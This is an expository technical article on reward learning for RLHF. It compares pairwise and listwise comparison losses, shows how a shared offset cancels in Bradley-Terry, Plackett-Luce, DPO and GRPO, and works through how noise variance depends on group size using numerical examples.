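# Pairwise and Listwise Comparisons in Reward Learning: Shared Offsets, Variance and Noise

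## What does it mean to learn from pairs or from whole lists?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples of human or automated judgement to score how good a piece of behaviour is. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer, a faithful summary or a robot arm that opens a drawer smoothly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT and many later assistants. The judgements are usually comparisons. A judge may compare two answers at a time or rank a longer list, and the training procedure may then treat the answers as pairs or as one group.

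### From judgements to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The reward model is often the same language model with its output layer replaced. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers from the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this third step the policy, the general term for any rule that picks actions.

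Later work most often copies the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used to train the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, gathered rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts, and fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The policy then generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored each response, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the probability of responses that scored well. From each score they subtracted a penalty, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the model before this stage, and β a constant. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model has learned to score accurately.

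An item is something being compared, usually a response to a prompt but sometimes a segment of a robot's behaviour. Items that share a prompt form a group. There are n groups of K items each, so the total number of items is N = nK. A shared offset, b(x), is an amount that depends only on the prompt x and is added to the reward of every item in the group. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write the true reward of response a as f(x, a) + b(x), where f separates good responses from bad ones and b is a nuisance term, such as the extra reward given when a prompt's subject makes raters generous to every answer. A contrast is a weighted sum of the rewards in a group, with weights that add to zero. Examples are the difference between two items' rewards, with weights 1 and −1, and one item's reward minus the group mean.

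A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. A pointwise loss fits each item's score separately, for example through the squared gap between the predicted and observed scores. A pairwise loss depends on two items of a group at a time; Lee and colleagues study one that takes the squared gap between the predicted and observed differences and averages it over all pairs. A listwise loss depends on all K items jointly. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) classes the loss it proposes as listwise, even though it is written as a sum over pairs, because the weight on each pair depends on where the model currently ranks both items in the full list.

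### Four responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j:

P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)] = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Neighbouring responses differ in reward by 1, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats D with probability 0.731 each. The probability rises to 0.881 for a gap of 2 and to 0.953 for the gap of 3 between A and D. Even with fixed rewards, the judge picks the worse response in more than a quarter of comparisons between neighbours. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two independent Bradley-Terry judges would agree that often if every pair had a reward gap of about 1.6.

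*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the formula's assumptions about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution instead gives the Thurstone model of 1927.) The paper also points out that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than the tournaments for which statisticians first used the model. In a public chatbot arena, 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas in reward modelling a response typically appears in just one. That is too few to estimate a separate strength for each response, so a neural network has to predict the reward from features of the text.

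The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to rankings. The judge picks the best item from the whole group, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with softmax probabilities, meaning in proportion to exp(r). If the items carry the numbers 1 to K in ranked order, then

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)], for k = 1 to K

| Response | True reward | exp(reward) | Chance of first place |
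|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
| D | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 |

To return the correct ranking, the judge must pick A from all four items (probability 0.644), B from the remaining three (0.665) and C over D (0.731). The product of these probabilities is 0.313. The judge returns the exact reverse with probability of about 0.0008. Winner feedback, which names only the best item, corresponds to the first factor alone. With two items (K = 2), the product has a single non-trivial factor. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the model then reduces to Bradley-Terry.

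### Three choices under two words

Writers use "pairwise" and "listwise" for at least three decisions, and an argument about one of them need not carry over to the others.

One choice is what to ask the judge. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between 4 and 9 responses at a time to speed up collection. A labeller who has read the prompt once can compare many answers to it. Others ask the judge to compare only two responses at a time. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) defends this for subjective tasks such as role-playing, where absolute quality scores are hard to define reliably. Its method randomly divides a group of sampled responses into disjoint pairs and has a judge pick the better response in each, so four responses get two comparisons out of a possible six. A judge can also give numerical scores,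 which some developers then convert into pairs. Lee and colleagues cite, among other cases, one reward model trained on pairs built from GPT-4's numerical ratings and another trained on pairs built from values that a search procedure had estimated.

Training can fit a ranking of K items jointly, by minimising the negative logarithm of its Plackett-Luce probability, or split it into its K(K−1)/2 implied pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each. For the order A, B, C, D, the joint loss at the true rewards is −log 0.313 = 1.16, while the losses for the six pairs add up to 1.24. The losses differ because splitting treats the six comparisons as independent. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

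Splitting can also cause overfitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared in K−1 separate updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a group in one batch element, which also saved computation because the reward model then processed each response only once. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the split and joint methods both converge to the true reward, and that the joint method is more precise in large samples.

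The remaining decision is how the algorithm turns the reward model's scores into an update during policy training. PPO compares each response's score with the prediction of a separately trained value function, so it doesn't need a second response to the same prompt. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws two responses per prompt and bases the update on the difference between their rewards. Other algorithms use larger groups of responses.

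These decisions can be made independently. InstructGPT collected lists, fitted pairs, and updated its policy without comparing samples. In a cleaner example from robotics, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. One condition fitted the full rankings with Plackett-Luce. Another used the same kind and number of ranking queries, but split each answer into its three, six or ten pairs for a Bradley-Terry fit. Both trained the policy with soft actor-critic, so only the loss differed.

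*Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, reverses this combination. It uses pairwise preferences to help train the reward model, but during policy training the reward model scores each sample in a group separately, partly to save computation. Scoring a group of G samples takes G evaluations, while comparing every pair takes G(G−1)/2. For 64 samples, that is 64 evaluations against 2,016, before repeating any comparisons to check whether the judge's answer changes with the order in which the samples are shown.

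### DPO and GRPO

Two training methods matter throughout the debate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dispenses with the separate reward model. It treats β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the reward of response y and puts that quantity straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other:

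loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly, so in DPO the choice of loss is also the choice of policy update. Liu and colleagues generalise the loss to lists of length K, and DPO is the case K = 2.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward but drops PPO's value function. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, the policy writes a group of responses to each question, 64 in the main experiment, and each response receives an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

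A_i = [r_i − mean(r)] / std(r)

For the four example responses, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 1.118, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

### The usual argument for pairs

The case for comparing two items at a time rests on a claim about offsets and a claim about variance.

The offset claim is that anything the items in a group have in common cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If a generous rater marks the four responses 7, 6, 5 and 4, every score is 5 too high, but A still leads B by 1. A pointwise loss penalizes the model unless it also fits the rater's generosity. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) offers this as an explanation for a gap in its own experiments. Pairwise losses give a model no direct incentive to change a quantity common to all responses to a prompt, whereas pointwise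 losses do, and in a model of limited capacity, changing that quantity competes with learning to rank. Wu and colleagues extend the point to policy training, where PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that differ by a constant shift, even though both hold the same information about preferences. These are arguments against pointwise training, but it is less clear whether they favour pairs over larger groups, since GRPO, for example, also subtracts whatever its group shares.

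The variance claim is that random error grows with the number of items compared, so pairs should have the least. Each item adds its own noise, and a sum of K independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance Kσ². The claim seems to be more an intuition than a theorem. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports something similar. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, results mostly improved as groups grew from 2 to 8 responses and then levelled off at 16, which the paper attributes to diminishing returns and increased noise. But the paper also attributes a reduction in variance to averaging over all the pairs in a group, and an average of K independent errors has variance σ²/K, which falls as K grows.

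Much therefore depends on whether a method sums or averages, and on whether the variance in question is that of the judge's answers, the fitted reward, or the policy update. Pairs do not start with low variance either. Lee and colleagues find that taking differences within a prompt removes the bias caused by an offset, but can make the estimate more variable than a pointwise fit when the offset was small.

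## Why does an offset shared by a group cancel?

A shared offset cancels whenever a method depends only on the differences between rewards in a group. The simplest way to cancel it is to subtract one reward from another, but taking a softmax over many items or subtracting the group mean also works. Let r(x, y) be the reward of response y to prompt x, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x) be the same reward with an offset added. As before, b = 5 for the generous rater who marked the four example responses 7, 6, 5 and 4.

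### Four derivations

With two items, the offset appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so A still beats B with probability 0.731.

In a softmax over K items, the offset becomes a factor common to the numerator and every term of the denominator:

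exp(r_i + b) / Σⱼ exp(r_j + b) = e^b exp(r_i) / [e^b Σⱼ exp(r_j)] = exp(r_i) / Σⱼ exp(r_j)

Adding an offset of 5 to every score multiplies each exponential, and therefore their total, by about 148, so A's share of the total stays at 0.644. Each factor of a Plackett-Luce probability is a softmax share of this kind, so the probability of the correct ranking is also unchanged, at 0.313.

Subtracting the group mean works because the mean rises by b as well:

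[r_i + b] − [mean(r) + b] = r_i − mean(r)

A's score minus the mean is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 before the shift and 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 after it.

The fourth case is the one that makes DPO possible. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, which has a known form:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

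r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a shared offset. It cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, which leaves only the log ratios in the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for ranked lists in the same way, using the Plackett-Luce model.

Suppose the four example responses are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/4, and β = 1. Then log Z is 1.054, and the log ratios are 0.946, −0.054, −1.054 and −2.054. If the rewards are 7, 6, 5 and 4 instead, log Z rises to 6.054 and the log ratios stay the same.

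### Any contrast will do

All four results follow from one rule. Take any contrast, with weights w_i that add to zero:

Σᵢ w_i (r_i + b) = Σᵢ w_i r_i + b Σᵢ w_i = Σᵢ w_i r_i

For A minus the group mean, the weights are 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. The converse also holds. If a quantity stays the same under every shared offset b, we can set b = −r_K and write the quantity as a function of the K − 1 differences r_i − r_K. For example, the softmax probability of item i equals 1/Σⱼ exp(r_j − r_i), although its usual formula has no minus sign.

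Cancellation is therefore no reason to prefer pairs to lists. With squared errors, the two approaches can even be the same loss. Lee and colleagues point out that their all-pairs loss doesn't require a loop over pairs, because centring the errors within each group gives exactly the same value. If e_i is the predicted score of item i minus its observed score, and ē is the group's mean error, then

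[2/(K(K−1))] Σ_{i<j} (e_i − e_j)² = [2/(K−1)] Σᵢ (e_i − ē)²

For errors of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the six squared differences add up to 20, an average of 3.33. The four squared deviations from the mean add up to 5, and two thirds of 5 is also 3.33. For K errors, the number of steps grows with K² when computing this average from the pairwise differences, but only with K when using the deviations.

A pointwise squared loss contains this same centred term plus one more. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split it as follows:

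mean(e²) = mean[(e − ē)²] + ē²

Suppose a model predicts the four true rewards perfectly, but the rater added 5 to each. All four errors are −5. The first term is 0 and the second is 25, so the whole loss comes from the offset. Dropping the second term gives a loss that ignores the offset for a group of any size.

### Reward equivalence, and why PPO is different

Wu and colleagues turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

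r(y|x) − r′(y|x) = δ(x)

They state in their first lemma that equivalent rewards give the same Bradley-Terry loss on any pair of responses and the same Plackett-Luce loss on any K responses. Preference data can therefore reveal a reward function only up to a separate unknown constant for each prompt, so comparing learned rewards across prompts is unsafe. A response with reward 2 on one prompt outscores a response with reward 1 on another, but adding 5 to every reward on the second prompt reverses the order without changing the fit to the data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that such a shift never changes which response to a prompt scores best, but it can change which responses developers keep when they filter a whole dataset by score.

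Rafailov and colleagues had already given the same definition and proved that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. In the formula for π_r above, adding b(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), so the factor cancels. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that DPO's log ratio can represent, the one with Z(x) = 1 for every prompt. DPO therefore loses no information about preferences by leaving out the offset.

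An offset thus has no effect on the policy that training should eventually reach. Wu and colleagues study the updates along the way. They call an algorithm invariant if, for a fixed set of prompts and responses, it makes identical updates under any two equivalent rewards. They prove that DPO and their own algorithm, P3O, are invariant, but PPO is not, given the same initial value function V.

A shared offset does not cancel immediately in PPO because PPO subtracts a learned prediction rather than a baseline computed from the same rewards. In the simplest case, the advantage of a response is r(y|x) − V(x). The offset b(x) cancels only if V(x) rises by exactly b(x), but V starts from the same values under both rewards and has to learn the change. Suppose V predicts 0.5 for the example prompt, the mean of the four true rewards. The advantages are then 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Adding an offset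 of 5 makes them 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5. Until V learns the offset, PPO's updates push up the probability of whichever response was sampled, including the worst.

PPO usually spreads the reward for a response over its tokens, the words or word fragments that the model writes one at a time. Wu and colleagues show in their proof that the offset then enters each token's advantage multiplied by a power of λγ, the product of two discount settings, which is at most 1. The exponent is larger for earlier tokens. With λγ = 0.95, an offset of 5 adds about 1.8 to the advantage of a token whose exponent is 20.

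These errors cancel on average. Before PPO applies its limits on update size, the offset contributes b(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x) to the expected update, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This term is 0 because the probabilities always add to 1. A single batch contains only a few of the possible responses, so the offset adds noise to its update. The offset can also change the sign of an advantage, and that sign determines whether PPO limits an increase or a decrease in a response's probability.

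The theorem counts against a separately learned V, and says nothing against larger groups. P3O's own derivation makes this clear. Wu and colleagues begin with an ordinary policy gradient, subtract the policy's mean reward r̄ from each reward, and rewrite the result as a sum over pairs:

Σ_y [r(y) − r̄] ∇π(y) = Σ_{y₁,y₂} [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] π(y₂) ∇π(y₁)

The left side subtracts the group mean and the right side compares pairs, but both give the same expected gradient. GRPO is also invariant, since a shared offset changes neither a reward's distance from the group mean nor the group's standard deviation. Wu and colleagues leave an extension to more than two ranked responses for future work. Developers can make even PPO invariant by first subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that used a human-written response as the reference.

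### Does anchoring add an invariance?

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, proposes a variant called anchored DPO, which subtracts a reference model's log-probability from the policy's log-probability for each response, divides by a temperature τ, and compares the results in a softmax. Lemma 2.1 of the paper concerns a shifted reward r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − h(s), where s is the context and a the action, here the prompt and the response. The optimal policy stays the same, as do all Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce probabilities, and anchored DPO inherits this "groupwise shift invariance". (The lemma calls h "context-independent", but h(s) plainly varies with the context. The proof needs it to be independent of the action.)

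The lemma is correct, but the formulas don't support Wang's further claim that standard methods lack this invariance. Let Δ be the difference between two responses' log-probabilities under the policy and Δ_ref the same difference under the reference model. The anchored pairwise loss depends on (Δ − Δ_ref)/τ, and without the anchor it would depend on Δ/τ. If Δ = 2, Δ_ref = 0.5 and τ = 1, the preferred response gets a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82 with the anchor and σ(2) = 0.88 without it. Adding 3 to both responses' scores changes neither probability, because each loss depends on a difference in which the 3 cancels.

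Ordinary DPO also has an anchor. The loss of Rafailov and colleagues includes π_ref for both responses, and it is identical to Wang's anchored pairwise loss when there is a definite winner and β = 1/τ. Wang obtains "standard DPO" by setting Δ_ref to zero, which is equivalent to giving every response the same reference probability. Wang therefore compares DPO with and without its reference model. Both versions ignore shared offsets, so this property cannot explain any advantage that Wang measures under noise.

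Anchoring, by contrast, subtracts a different number from each response's score, so it can correct for tendencies that vary within a group, provided the reference model has them too. If both models give long responses low probabilities because they contain more tokens, the subtraction removes much of that effect. Shift invariance cancels length bias only if all the responses have the same length, although Wang lists length bias among the baselines it cancels.

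### Pairing alone is not enough

Some pairwise losses don't cancel the offset at all. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method for simulated robots called LiRE. It builds ranked lists of behaviour segments, takes pairs from them, and trains a reward model with

P(1 beats 2) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

With LiRE, rewards of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.75 that the first is preferred. Adding 10 to both rewards lowers it to 13/24, or 0.54, while Bradley-Terry gives 0.88 in both cases. Doubling the original rewards to 6 and 2 leaves LiRE's probability at 0.75 but raises Bradley-Terry's to 0.98.

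The formula needs positive rewards, so Choi and colleagues give each time step a reward of 1 + tanh(f), where f is the network's output, and sum these over a segment. The result is equivalent to exponentiating a Bradley-Terry reward. If r = exp(s), then r₁/(r₁ + r₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂), so LiRE depends on the ratio of two rewards, while Bradley-Terry depends on their difference. A rater's generosity does no harm here because the labels are preferences and contain no scores. But adding a constant to the learned reward changes the loss, so the data help determine the reward's zero point. Choi and colleagues found this useful in their experiments, so shift invariance is not always an advantage.

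A shared offset cancels because the model uses the exponential of each reward. Suppose a pairwise model instead gives item 1 the probability φ(r₁)/[φ(r₁) + φ(r₂)] for some positive, continuous function φ. An offset b added to both rewards cancels for all rewards only if φ(r + b)/φ(r) is the same for every r, and only exponential functions (or a constant) satisfy that for every b. The same condition applies to lists of any length. If a softmax used the rewards themselves instead of their exponentials, rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the first item a probability of 0.40, and adding 10 to each reward would lower it to 0.28.

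### Disturbances that do not cancel

The rule for contrasts requires b to be the same for every item in the group. Many habits of real judges make b vary between items. In the table, A's true reward is 2 and B's is 1. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the disturbed scores.

| Disturbance | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
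| Rater adds 5 to both | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Rater doubles every score | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B has a different rater, who adds 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Judge adds 0.5 to the response shown first, here B | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Judge adds 0.01 per word; A has 100 words and B has 250 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Rater adds 7 on a scale that ends at 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only adding 5 to every score leaves A's lead intact. The last row shows that even equal generosity toward every response can fail to cancel if the scale has a ceiling, because the best responses' scores have no room to rise.

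When each item has its own rater, the average of the raters' offsets cancels, but their deviations from that average remain. In the table, the offsets are 0 and 3. Their average of 1.5 cancels, leaving A 1.5 too low and B 1.5 too high, which is enough to reverse their order. This can happen in HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, each response had a single annotator, who rated it independently, so two responses to the same prompt may reflect two people's standards. The natural remedy is to have one rater score the whole group.

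Developers can correct for position effects by showing the pair again in the opposite order. A's lead is 1.5 when A comes first and 0.5 when B comes first, and the average is the true lead of 1. To correct for length effects, developers must either estimate how much each word adds to the score or compare responses of similar length. Adding more items to the comparison removes neither effect.

A difference in scale is the one disturbance in the table that a simple group calculation can remove. If a rater turns each reward r_i into a·r_i + b, with a positive, subtracting the mean removes b and leaves everything multiplied by a. The standard deviation is also multiplied by a, so dividing by it removes the scale:

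[(a·r_i + b) − (a·mean(r) + b)] / [a·std(r)] = [r_i − mean(r)] / std(r)

Doubling the example rewards to 4, 2, 0 and −2 leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged at 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Without this division, a rater who uses twice the range has squared differences four times as large and therefore more influence on a squared loss.

However, the division removes differences in scale whether they come from a rater's habits or from real differences in quality. Four nearly identical responses with rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 also get these advantages, as if the gaps between them were just as important. With only two items, the advantages show only which one scored higher. Each reward lies half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always 1 and −1 (or 0.71 and −0.71 with the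 K − 1 version of the standard deviation). Larger groups keep some information about spacing. For example, rewards of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so one response is still far ahead of three tied ones.

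## How does variance change with the number of items when rewards are numbers?

When a judge gives each item a numerical score, noise grows with the size of the group if the algorithm adds up differences and shrinks if it averages them. To see why, write the observed reward of item i as

r_i = s_i + b + e_i

where s_i is the item's own quality, b is the shared offset, and e_i is a random error with mean zero and variance v, independent of the other errors. In a contrast with weights w_i, the offset cancels and the noise has variance

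Var(Σ w_i e_i) = v Σ w_i²

The formulas and table in the next part are direct calculations from this rule, not results from a paper.

### Three contrasts and a sum

A pair difference has weights 1 and −1, so its noise variance is 2v. An item minus the mean of the K − 1 others has one weight of 1 and K − 1 weights of −1/(K − 1):

v[1 + (K − 1)/(K − 1)²] = vK/(K − 1)

An item minus the whole group's mean, which includes the item itself, has one weight of 1 − 1/K and K − 1 weights of −1/K:

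v[(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K²] = v(1 − 1/K)

| K | Pair difference | Item minus mean of others | Item minus group mean | Sum of the item's K − 1 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2v | 2v | 0.50v | 2v |
| 4 | 2v | 1.33v | 0.75v | 12v |
| 8 | 2v | 1.14v | 0.88v | 56v |

The group-mean column rises with K, which seems to favour small groups. But an item's own reward is part of the group mean, so subtracting the mean also removes some of the signal, and it removes most in small groups:

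r_i − mean(r) = [(K − 1)/K] × [r_i − mean of the others]

*Le Critique* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both use this identity to relate two ways of training a policy: GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, and RLOO, which compares each response with the mean of the others.

Suppose an item is truly 1 better than the average of the others, and v = 1. In a group of two, centring leaves a signal of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.71. In a group of eight, the signal is 0.875 and the noise 0.94, a ratio of 0.94. Dividing by (K − 1)/K restores the signal to 1 in both cases, and the noise variance is then 2v for the group of two and 1.14v for the group of eight. It can't fall below v, because the item's own error remains however many others are averaged.

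The sum in the last column equals K(r_i − mean(r)), so its variance is vK(K − 1). This is the quantity for which the usual intuition is right. Its K − 1 differences all contain e_i, so its variance is higher than it would be if they were independent (12v instead of 6v when K = 4). But the signal also grows by a factor of K − 1. A developer who sums over pairs and keeps the same learning rate takes larger steps as K grows, and may mistake the resulting instability for noisier data.

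Extra items help when the target is an item's standing in its group, or when one model has to fit all the rewards. But if the only aim is to learn how much better A is than B, and nothing links their qualities to those of other items, rewards for C and D add no information and the variance stays at 2v.

### A fixed number of prompts or a fixed number of items

Reward models do explain many rewards at once. The simplest case has a single feature z, such as the number of correct steps in a solution, and a single unknown slope θ, so that s_i = θz_i. Each prompt has its own offset, so only differences within groups reveal θ. The least-squares estimate has variance v/S, where S is the sum of (z − group mean of z)² over all items. If z has variance τ² among the responses to a prompt, each group contributes (K − 1)τ² to S on average. The information about θ, meaning the inverse of the variance,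 is therefore

n(K − 1)τ²/v = N(1 − 1/K)τ²/v

The two sides are equal because N = nK, but they answer different practical questions. The table takes τ² = v = 1.

| K | Information from 1,000 prompts | Information from 8,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 8 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

Moving from pairs to groups of eight gives seven times as much information per prompt, but only 1.75 times as much per scored response. The first figure matters when prompts are scarce and extra responses are easy to get, and the second when scored responses are the main expense. At equal N, no group size gives twice the information of pairs, because the factor 1 − 1/K is 1/2 for pairs and always stays below 1.

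*Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) covers a close counterpart in experimental design, where an experimenter has four treatments but can test only two at a time, in blocks with their own offsets. Some of the information about the treatments is then in the block totals, where the offsets obscure it. Suppose a judge gives twelve scores to the same four responses, each score has noise variance v, and each sitting has its own offset. Three sittings with all four responses estimate A's lead over B with variance 0.67v, while six sittings, one for each possible pair, give a variance of v. The pairs therefore have an efficiency of 2/3, which is also the ratio of 1 − 1/2 to 1 − 1/4. According to the paper, smaller blocks can more than make up for this loss if they make the measurements less noisy. Here, the noise variance per score would have to fall by more than a third.

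Larger groups also have a drawback, because the same number of items covers fewer prompts. With 8,000 items, groups of eight cover 1,000 prompts, while pairs cover 4,000. Lee and colleagues separate the two effects in their error bounds for the all-pairs squared loss. For linear rewards, the main noise term is proportional to vd/N, where d is the number of independent directions in which the features of responses to one prompt differ. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it cannot show the factor of two between pairs and large groups. When the learner instead chooses from a finite list of reward functions, the bound also has a term proportional to F²/n, where F is the largest size of any predicted reward. Extra responses to the same prompts don't reduce that term, because they carry no information about prompts the learner hasn't seen.

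A small extension of the slope example shows when this matters enough to favour pairs. Suppose the slope varies between prompts with variance ω², the aim is to estimate its average, and every group has a feature spread of exactly (K − 1)τ². The variance of the estimate is then

(K/N) × [ω² + v/((K − 1)τ²)]

The variance is smallest near K = 1 + √v/(τω). With τ² = v = 1 and ω = 0.5, the best group size is three. With ω = 1 it is two, so pairs give lower variance than any larger group at equal N. If the slope is the same for every prompt, larger groups always give lower variance. The best group size therefore depends on how much the meaning of a feature changes from one prompt to the next, as well as on the noise variance.

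### All pairs and centred errors

The equality of the all-pairs and centred squared losses has a short proof. Let x₁, …, x_K be any numbers and let d_i = x_i − x̄, so that the d_i add to zero. Summing over every ordered pair gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ (x_i − x_j)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (d_i² + d_j² − 2d_i d_j) = 2K Σᵢ d_i² − 2(Σᵢ d_i)² = 2K Σᵢ d_i²

The double sum counts each pair twice, so halving it gives

Σ_{i<j} (x_i − x_j)² = K Σᵢ (x_i − x̄)²

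*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) proves the same identity for vectors. In *Gradient Aligned Regression via Pairwise Losses*, Zhu, Yang and Jerby (2024) use the version for single numbers to train regression models. They show that half the squared difference between two prediction errors, averaged over all ordered pairs, equals the variance of the errors. They study only data without noise or outliers.

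If x_i is the prediction error for item i, the two losses differ only by the factor K. They have the same minimum, and their gradients point in the same direction, so neither is less sensitive to noise. A difference beyond this factor can arise only with another loss or when the algorithm uses only some of the pairs.

Splitting a group of K items into K/2 separate pairs leaves out the comparisons between items in different pairs. In the slope example, each pair contributes τ² to S on average, so the pairs together contribute Kτ²/2, while the full group would contribute (K − 1)τ². The split therefore keeps two thirds of the information when K = 4 and four sevenths when K = 8. A single well-chosen pair can keep much more. If the feature values of the four example responses equal their true rewards, the whole group contributes 5 to S, and A and D alone contribute 4.5. The developer must choose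 the pair by a feature rather than by the noisy scores, because the highest observed score tends to have a positive error and the lowest a negative one, which exaggerates the gap.

### One random pair or all of them

*GroupDPO* makes a more general argument for using every pair, which also covers the logistic loss of DPO. Each prompt has a set of positive responses, P, and a set of negative ones, N_g. The random-pair method draws one response uniformly from each set and computes the gradient of the DPO loss on that pair, g_pair. The all-pairs method computes the average gradient over all |P| × |N_g| positive-negative pairs, g_AP. For a given group, g_AP is exactly the expected value of g_pair. Both therefore have the same overall mean, μ, and

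E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_AP − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_AP‖²

The last term is the extra variance from picking a pair at random. It cannot be negative, so averaging all pairs never gives higher variance than using one random pair. Replacing a random quantity with its average given the data is called Rao-Blackwellisation.

In the running example, let A and B be positive and C and D negative. Suppose the model's scores are the true rewards multiplied by a single parameter, which currently equals 1. The gradient for a pair with gap g has size g × σ(−g), which is 0.238 for A and C, 0.142 for A and D, 0.269 for B and C, and 0.238 for B and D. Drawing one pair at random gives one of these four values, while the all-pairs method always gives their mean, 0.222.

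For the inequality to hold, both methods must start from the same group and the same model parameters, and the random pair must be drawn uniformly from the positive and negative sets. The inequality doesn't cover a pair made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, or group losses with a different expected gradient. Wrong labels affect both methods, since averaging over pairs leaves a mislabelled response in the group. The inequality also doesn't adjust for differences in computation. For a group of 16, the all-pairs method processes 16 responses and the random-pair method processes two, so the same computation could cover eight times as many prompts with random pairs.

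The paper's experiments partly support the argument. The all-pairs method had smaller and steadier gradients than the random-pair method. It also raised the average benchmark score from 48.5 to 52.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 56.5 to 59.6 for a 32-billion-parameter model. But it lowered the score from 32.8 to 31.8 for a 4-billion-parameter model, so less gradient noise evidently doesn't guarantee a better model. The all-pairs method had a smaller advantage over a method that paired the best positive response with the worst negative one.

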